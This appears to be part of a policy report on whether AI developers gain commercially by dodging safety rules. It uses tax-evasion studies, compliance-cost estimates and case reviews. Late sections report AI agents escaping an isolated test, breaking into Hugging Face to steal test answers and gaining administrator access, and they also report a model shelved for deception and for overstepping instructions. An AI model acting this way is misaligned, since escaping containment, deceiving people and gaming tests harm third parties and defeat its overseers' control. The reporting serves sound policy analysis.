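The researchers compared groups that had to report with groups in the same country and industry that did not, from 2007 to 2021. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of groups would have followed similar paths without the reform. The reporting groups' effective tax rate rose by 2.8 percentage points and their sales fell by about 5% relative to the others, though the sales effect took about four years to become clear. The researchers also compared industries in which all of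 the top four firms had to report with industries in which none did. The top four's share, which averaged about 21% across all industries, fell by 2 percentage points in the reporting industries relative to the rest. The largest firm's share did not change by a statistically significant amount.

The 5% gap between the two sets of companies overstates what the reporting groups lost, because a customer who moves from a reporting group to a comparison group lowers one set's sales and raises the other's. The gap also doesn't show how much of the business went to companies that had always paid in full, and some of the comparison groups probably avoided taxes too.

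Large companies also faced other changes in those years, including Brexit, new EU data protection rules and antitrust cases. To separate these from the reporting rule, Bajgar and colleagues compared groups just above and just below €750 million, a threshold that did not apply to any of the other changes. Among groups within €47 million of the line, those that had to report grew 33 points less, an implausibly large effect for a confidential tax form. The difference shrank to 15 points within €100 million and 6 points within €200 million, where it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers rely on the 5% figure for the typical group. Their tax estimate is also uncertain, because the large groups' tax rates fluctuated before 2016 and earlier studies found a rise of only 1 to 2 points.

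In these two studies, the US companies sold more when avoidance became easier, and the European groups sold less when it became harder. This is fairly good evidence that large avoiders gain ground on their rivals, but weaker evidence of how much they gain. The evidence on evasion is less solid because no one has comparable records of what evaders sell.

### Does competition from cheats spread cheating?

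If honest firms start cheating because their rivals do, a small amount of evasion could grow until the rule stops working. Karlinger (2008) explains how in *The Underground Economy in the Late 1990s*. A firm that operates off the books pays no payroll tax and ignores health and safety standards, so its workers cost less. It can then undercut a registered firm, which has to go off the books too or risk closing.

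Karlinger tested for a link between competition and the underground economy in 42 countries from 1995 to 2000. A one-standard-deviation increase in the intensity of competition was associated with an underground economy larger by 4% of GDP. The link was weaker in rich countries with high taxes and little corruption, perhaps because registered firms there get useful public services in return. The measurements are rough, since the competition score comes from a survey of managers and the size of the underground economy is estimated from cash or electricity use. In some versions of the analysis, the link was not statistically significant.

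Company data from China fit the same idea. Cai and Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, compared industrial firms' reported profits with those implied by national accounting methods, and found more avoidance where competition was stronger. Cai, Liu and Xiao, in *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*, used data on more than 20,000 firms from 1995 to 2002 and found that firms in a weak position also hid a larger share of their profits. Similarly, Pittman and Podolski (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in import competition cut firms' effective tax rates by 9%, with the strongest effect among firms that were short of money.

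Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance*, found that tax avoidance first rises and then falls as competition increases. They argue that managers facing more competition fear the consequences of poor results more and so look harder for tax savings, but that competition also makes those savings worth less to shareholders.

In theory, the share of sales that firms hide also depends on the kind of competition they face. *Tax Evasion and Competition* (Goerke and Runkel, 2007) models an industry in which each firm hides an amount of revenue that depends only on the tax rate and the risk of detection. If entering the industry becomes cheaper, more firms join and each sells less, so the hidden amount is a larger share of its sales. Evasion then makes up for some of the lost market power. If customers instead become more sensitive to price, the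 hidden share falls. In this model, evasion affects the market only by making entry worthwhile for more firms. If the number of firms is fixed, a firm's evasion doesn't change how much it produces.

These studies measure how hard firms compete, not whether their rivals cheat. Yimam, Asmare and Moore (2023), in *Does Competition from the Informal Sector Reduce Tax Compliance*, came closer to measuring cheating by rivals. They used ten years of tax records for 408 registered firms in Addis Ababa to identify which ones the tax office had fined for under-reporting income. They then asked the owners how much competition from unregistered firms, which pay no business income tax, hindered them, without revealing that the survey was about tax. Firms that called this competition a major obstacle were 19 percentage points less likely to have a clean record than firms that called it no obstacle.

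That is a large difference, but it comes from only 315 firms and is only a correlation. Firms might evade because untaxed rivals reduce their profits, or because they resent paying when others don't. Struggling firms might also both evade more and complain more. The interviews took place in 2019, after the period the tax records cover, so the researchers can't tell which came first. The link appeared among firms with up to 30 employees but not among the 72 larger ones, though 72 firms are too few to settle much.

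An AI developer that sees a rival skip a test without punishment may start skipping tests too. The tax studies make that plausible, but most of them cover markets where many firms make ordinary products. They don't test a market like frontier AI, where very few firms are in an intense race.

### When a dodger keeps the advantage

The tax research points to three conditions for dodgers to profit at the expense of compliant firms. Some firms must be more able or willing to dodge than others, newcomers must find it hard to enter the market, and the savings from dodging must change prices or speed.

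The condition that some can dodge more easily than others holds for frontier AI, mainly because the states' heavier duties fall only on large developers and an outsider may owe nothing. The large American labs have more similar opportunities to dodge, since each writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. Their willingness can still differ, just as some Finnish sellers declared their sales although all had the same chance to hide them.

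If all the large labs weakened their frameworks by the same amount, none would gain on the others, just as equal tax avoidance leaves relative sales unchanged. But the public would still be less safe, so the rule can fail at its main purpose even when competition between the labs looks fair.

**Entry barriers are clearly high.** Training a model above the states' threshold takes computing power that few companies can afford, so newcomers cannot quickly enter and compete the gains away, as they do in home care. A developer that successfully dodged a rule could expect to keep much of the benefit, though competition from rivals that already have such models would limit it. In the experiments, evaders gave up about a third of their tax saving even with only five sellers per market.

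Entry barriers mostly determine whether evaders or their customers get the gain, and they don't protect firms that comply. If entry were easy, many evaders could push prices down until none of them made much money, and honest firms would still suffer. Safety rules could likewise burden compliant developers without defectors profiting.

The condition that the saving must affect price or speed holds for some safety duties and not others. Writing a safety framework costs the same whether a model has a million users or a hundred million, so a developer that skips it saves a fixed sum and, as with a lower rate of profit tax, has no reason to charge less. A fixed cost can still matter if it stops a developer from starting a project, as research costs did in the patent example, but paperwork is unlikely to do that to a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

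A safeguard that checks every request is different because it adds to the cost of each one. If it made up 3.3% of that cost, a rival that left it out would have the same advantage as the tax avoider in the worked example. Testing that delays a release adds nothing to the cost of a request, but it may matter more because a rival that skips it can sell a better model while the tests run.

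## What do safety rules cost the AI developers that follow them?

A safety rule can require a developer to spend money on staff, paperwork, tests and outside evaluators. It can also delay a release and make the model less useful. Good figures are scarce, and most come from governments, companies or think tanks with a stake in the answer. For a large developer, paperwork is probably the smallest of these burdens and delay the largest.

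### Staff and paperwork

Most official estimates concern ordinary businesses. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants, would be worth about €170,000. Meeting the rules would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission was promoting the law, so it had an interest in a low figure. The estimate also leaves out the duties for general-purpose models, which the EU added later.

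*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, published by AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, puts the possible burden in the billions of dollars across the economy, but calls official compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its alternative is to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need, which is hardly better evidence. A total for thousands of businesses is also a poor guide to the cost of laws that cover a handful of AI developers.

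Those developers had already written much of what the laws require. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how its existing practices match California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI acknowledges that the document overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework. Writing it took staff time, but one document covered two jurisdictions, so the second set of rules cost less to follow than the first. That weakens the complaint about a patchwork of rules, at least while the rules resemble each other.

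The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's deadline for reporting a safety incident is much shorter than California's and applies once a developer has a "reasonable belief" that one occurred. A company that operates in both states has to staff for the shorter deadline.

If compliance takes a team of about 30 well-paid lawyers and engineers, at a cost of $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it.

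### Testing and outside evaluation

Testing and monitoring can cost much more than paperwork because they use computing power. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new system that monitors its models for dangerous behavior during training and testing. Simple detectors check every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimated that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

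If the $20 billion company spent $1 billion a year running models that needed such monitoring, the monitoring would add $200 million, or 20 times the cost of its compliance team. OpenAI's figure is a rough average, and the extra cost varies widely between tasks. OpenAI also has some reason to publish a large number, because it wants credit for caution and has called for shared standards that would bind its rivals. The state laws don't set a minimum amount of monitoring, so this cost is mostly OpenAI's own choice.

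No comparable figure exists for the yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The fate of similar proposals elsewhere suggests that developers expect audits to be a burden. New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from its bill after fierce opposition, CSIS found. California's legislature added such a requirement in July 2025 and then took it out of the final text. Opponents may have worried more about what an auditor would find than about the auditor's fee. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let a US government center evaluate their models before release, so they evidently find some outside testing worthwhile.

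### Delay

Suppose a new model would add 5%, or $1 billion a year, to the example company's revenue. A 30-day delay would then cost about $82 million in revenue, more than eight times the compliance team's annual budget.

The $82 million is lost revenue. If half of each extra dollar goes on running the model, the company loses $41 million in profit. The calculation assumes that the company never recovers the sales, which is reasonable if the model's successor arrives on the original date, so that the delayed model has 30 fewer days on the market. But it ignores existing customers who switch to a rival during the delay. If customers worth 1% of revenue left for a year, the company would lose another $200 million in revenue. A test that runs while the company is still preparing the launch causes no delay and uses only staff time and computing power.

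Developers consider even a few weeks valuable. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

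Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Their salaries are a small part of the cost compared with the progress they would have made in their old jobs, which nobody can estimate with confidence. Amodei has a reason to stress the sacrifice because he is campaigning for a slowdown across the industry (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

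California's law imposes no waiting period, and a developer does not need the state's approval to release a model. The law delays a release mainly by holding the developer to its own framework, if that framework promises a test the model has not yet passed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a stricter rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Delays in writing those documents would then hold up training.

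### Lost usefulness

Safeguards can also make a model slower, more expensive or less willing to help. The clearest figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which tested filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. If revenue fell in proportion to refusals, the company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $76 million a year, though few people cancel a subscription over one refusal.

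A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests and added about 1% to computing costs, down from 23.7%. Anthropic sells these models and benefits from showing that its safeguards are cheap, but the drop is large enough to matter for competition. At the earlier figure, a rival that left out the filters would have a far bigger cost advantage than the tax avoider whose effective costs were 3.3% lower, while at 1% the advantage would be small.

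Safety training can also weaken a model's other abilities. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained an open reasoning model to refuse harmful requests and found that it then scored lower on reasoning tests. Training on bare refusals made the model safest but reduced its scores much more than training on refusals that included some reasoning. Frontier developers have more elaborate training methods, so the loss for their models may be smaller.

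Restricting access to a model directly reduces sales. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the federal government barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, in June. The June restriction was compulsory, but it was an export control, which none of the state safety laws would have imposed.

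### Would developers have paid anyway?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had also become more persistent in finishing tasks, which customers want, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

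OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap lasted roughly a month. A gap that long would cost the example company about $82 million. OpenAI has not published its own figure for the shelved model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of an OpenAI statement, reports OpenAI as saying that another decision in September, to pause training and evaluation of its most capable model, put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

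The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not come from regulation. Jain cited the company's own standards, and no regulator ordered the decision. Overstepping instructions is not in itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Politics may have played a part, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A model that deceives its users is also a worse product, and a sensible company might hold it back.

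A law requiring OpenAI to shelve the model would have cost the company almost nothing extra, but it would have imposed a new cost on any less careful rival that would otherwise have released such a model. A rule that requires what the best developers already do therefore helps them against their competitors, provided the competitors obey it.

Developers can also loosen voluntary safeguards when they become expensive. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A legal duty would remove this flexibility, but how much it would restrict OpenAI depends on which promises the law covers. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness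 Framework separate from the document it wrote for legal purposes, and says the older framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If regulators can enforce only the legal document, OpenAI can still loosen the practices that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

### What developers get back

Preventing incidents takes time but can also avoid delays. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and then found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually resumed the work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights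 AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A two-week pause that delayed the example company's release by the same amount would cost it about $38 million, nearly four years of its compliance budget. Isolating the research systems better beforehand might have avoided some of that cost, though the evidence about Astra's hacking ability would have justified caution anyway.

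Signing the EU's Code of Practice also brings regulatory benefits. The Commission has told signatories to expect less administrative work and more legal certainty, and has warned other providers that they may receive more requests for information. The AI Act also lets the Commission take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This is useful to a company that faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, but how useful will stay unclear until the Commission has decided some cases.

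Customer trust is the hardest benefit to measure. The example company's compliance team would pay for itself if it brought in or kept $20 million of business, or 0.1% of revenue, at a 50% margin. A few large contracts with banks or hospitals could bring in that much. But customers reward compliance only if they can recognize it, and an evader that publishes a false safety report looks as trustworthy as an honest company until someone catches it. Rivals also get some of the benefit, because an accident at one developer could frighten customers away from all of them.

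### Small developers and large ones

Paperwork takes a larger share of a small company's revenue because most of it costs the same whatever a company earns. The cost of a delay grows with sales. The table applies the earlier example to companies of three sizes.

| Annual revenue | Cost of a $10 million compliance team | Cost of a 30-day delay to a release that adds 5% to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | $0.2 million (0.4%) |
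| $500 million | 2% | $2 million (0.4%) |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | $82 million (0.4%) |

In this example, paperwork costs more than delay only for companies with less than about $2.4 billion in revenue. A real start-up would hire a smaller team. It might also depend on a single release that doubles its revenue, and a 30-day delay would then cost it 8% of a year's sales.

The $500 million revenue threshold for the states' heavier duties spares small developers the worst of this burden. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company gets no relief. Developers just above the threshold spend the largest share of their revenue on these duties, about 2% in the example, which gives those just below it a reason to stay there.

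Earlier bills set their threshold at $100 million of spending on training. Salib argued that very few start-ups have that much to spend on computing, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The EU's threshold depends mainly on computing power, so a young company with a very large model and hardly any revenue would face the full systemic-risk duties. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that small firms can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring the new compliance team that AI-specific rules may require.

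### Evidence from data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the closest large test of how a costly digital rule affects market share. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers. One possible reason is that they trusted large suppliers to comply, which would make a reputation for compliance commercially valuable.

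Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinized most. The first large fine, €50 million against Google, came only in January 2019, so website owners may have become less careful when they saw no early penalties.

Other researchers found lasting damage to smaller companies. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente compared companies around the world with more and less exposure to European customers. Exposure to the GDPR cut profits by 8% and sales by 2% on average. Small technology companies suffered almost twice the average effect, while large ones were hardly affected. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

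These results support the complaint that regulation favors big incumbents. They give much weaker support to the claim that it favors companies that break the rules, because none of the three studies measured whether companies that broke the GDPR gained customers from those that obeyed it. The GDPR covers small firms, whereas the state AI laws exempt them from the most expensive duties, so the state laws should do less to push small developers out.

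## Which AI developers have broken or escaped safety rules, and did it pay?

Critics have accused several leading AI developers of breaking safety rules or getting around them, but none of the best-known cases has yet led to a public fine. Many of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety policies and argues for stricter standards, which gives it a reason to look for violations. But it works mostly from the companies' published documents, so others can check its claims.

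### OpenAI and California's law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning it might help someone do serious damage by hacking. At that rating, OpenAI's safety framework calls for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, breaking its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

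OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had explained the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, saying the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, notes that the safety report's introduction describes OpenAI as "activating associated safeguards",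 but OpenAI concedes on a later page that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

No independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. California's Attorney General could take it to court afterwards, but his office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

SB 53 lets a company amend its framework, so OpenAI could probably have avoided the problem by adding a sentence about long-range autonomy. If it did break the law, it gained almost nothing that the amendment would not have given it, so the violation looks more like carelessness than a calculated risk.

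The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published a framework in May to satisfy regulators, saying it would rate each new model from one to three for risks from hacking, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says these do not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and said the May framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

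This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone can see that the ratings are missing. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 also requires a public summary of risk assessments at each release. Three releases and four categories make 12 ratings, so leaving them out saved OpenAI almost nothing if it had done the assessments. If it had skipped the loss-of-control assessment, it saved more, and the public lost information about a risk that OpenAI considers serious.

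### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The clearest breach of a company's own rule took place before SB 53 became law. On August 20, 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a framework (xAI, 2025) that allowed a model's release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model.

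xAI released the model anyway. It said that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that its safety training was partly to blame, because that training taught the model to answer every question that showed no clear harmful intent. The sentence that set the limit made no exception for coding models. Gallagher argues that a loss of control is a greater danger with this kind of model, which can run programs and edit files by itself.

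Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the policy. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI never directly acknowledged a violation. No authority could act, because the limit was voluntary and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until a month later. A large developer that did the same today would risk a fine of up to $1 million if the limit were in its SB 53 framework and the model were big enough for the law to cover.

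The breach is publicly known because xAI published both the limit and the score. A company that set no numerical limit could have released the same model without breaking any promise, and one that kept the score private would have escaped notice. Public accusations therefore depend as much on which companies publish checkable promises as on which are careless.

xAI's next reported score was safer. Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. A new framework from xAI (2025) is dated December 31, the day before SB 53 took effect, and xAI (2026) issued another in June that uses terms from the EU's Code of Practice.

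### Google's unannounced model

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a slower, more careful reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

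According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model's evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents, and the Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had been using the new model all along.

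That conclusion is an inference from the timing, and Google did not confirm it. Even if it is right, Google may have done the tests and published the results a week late. Users would then have lacked information for seven days, but the company would not have skipped any safety work. If Google had not finished testing, it gained a week's head start.

### Anthropic's two frameworks and its dropped promise

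Anthropic, which many people regard as the most safety-conscious large developer, has legally escaped obligations. It publicly supported SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, by then in use for more than two years, set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them does not violate the law.

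This makes Anthropic an avoider. SB 53 encouraged it to become one, because the law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but sets few minimum standards for what they must promise. OpenAI also keeps two documents, in much the same way.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed the central promise of its voluntary policy, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the promise had created great pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments.

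Karnofsky's argument resembles the finding that higher tax fines lead people to hide more. The public could gain from the weaker promise if removing the penalty for an honest answer makes the answers more honest, but it also loses its main assurance that Anthropic would act on a bad result. In 2024, the analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept long delays.

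Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment, which doesn't fit the prediction neatly. However, it was free to choose when to postpone and for how long, which it would not have been under the old promise.

### Meta and the EU code

In July 2025 Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to follow the Act, but without the lighter administrative load the Commission had promised signatories.

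Meta has published more about its safety work since refusing the code. By June 2026 it had released a fuller safety framework and climbed from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking of AI companies. A company may reject a set of commitments because of the legal risk and still do much of the safety work they call for.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor goes without them, and an earlier version of Anthropic's policy contained a similar clause. Google DeepMind warned in the 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of them made the pledge conditional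 on what competitors did.

The companies justify these clauses by how little extra risk their own model would add. If a criminal can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model offers little more help. A company that kept its safeguards would then bear the burden without making anyone much safer.

This reasoning works for misuse but not for accidents. Suppose each unsafeguarded model has a 1% chance per year of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster. Two such models together have almost a 2% chance, so the second developer's safeguards still reduce the risk by almost as much as they did before the first developer dropped its own. A clause that treated misuse and loss of control separately would be easier to defend.

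The clauses also make it easier for one careless developer to lower other developers' standards. In the tax research, firms with untaxed rivals were more likely to cheat, but they had to break the law to do it. An AI developer with such a clause can lower its standards without breaking its promises. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage only if the rival's standards don't keep falling.

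### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious incident so far involved conduct that SB 53 did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking, and it meant to keep the test isolated from the internet. The AI agents found a software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 hostile actions, according to a letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

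According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

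California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a compulsory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under that law, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report list making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

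General laws still applied. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and demanded that it stop such tests until it could run them safely. California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state says OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards and gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted documents. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company would keep working with the Attorney General.

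In August, between the break-in and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack on OpenAI's own systems, although the state alleges that agents gained administrator access to those too.

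OpenAI had both a commercial and a public-spirited reason to ask. It was already paying for extensive monitoring of its models, so a legal duty to monitor would add little to its costs but could add a lot to the costs of a rival that monitors less. Large companies often welcome such rules, which can still be good.

### Scoring the companies

Individual incidents are a poor guide to the industry because they depend on who gets caught. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to compare companies more systematically. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their scores on the US university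 scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
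| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

The index does not measure lawbreaking. Only four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, and others cover military work and whether a company endorsed a public statement about superintelligence. Its evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in. The five highest-scoring companies are the five that answered the institute's survey. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's score.

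In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The researchers used only what the companies had disclosed, so some of the eleven may have had good security but published no evidence of it.

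The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check because signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. xAI produced a draft by then, but Gallagher says it consisted largely of placeholders, and the full version came six months late. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed it in 2026. The institute also called on Mistral, the French signatory, to publish a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks, but they were not among the original signatories, so they broke no promise.

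### What did defectors gain?

The three companies with the best safety grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also make the strongest publicly available models. None of the three companies with failing grades makes a model as strong. If safety grades were unrelated to model strength, the chance of the same three companies out of nine leading both lists would be 1 in 84, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence. The top three have also done well commercially. In the spring of 2026, Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year.

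That counts against the idea that careless developers generally win, but it doesn't show that safety work helped the leaders get ahead. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all founded in 2023, years after OpenAI and DeepMind, and DeepSeek has also had to work around American limits on chip exports. The older companies had more money, researchers and computing power before most of these rules and commitments existed. A rich company can afford a large safety team, and a company with a very capable model has more dangerous abilities to test for. The leaders' success could therefore explain their good safety grades, even if safety work didn't help them succeed.

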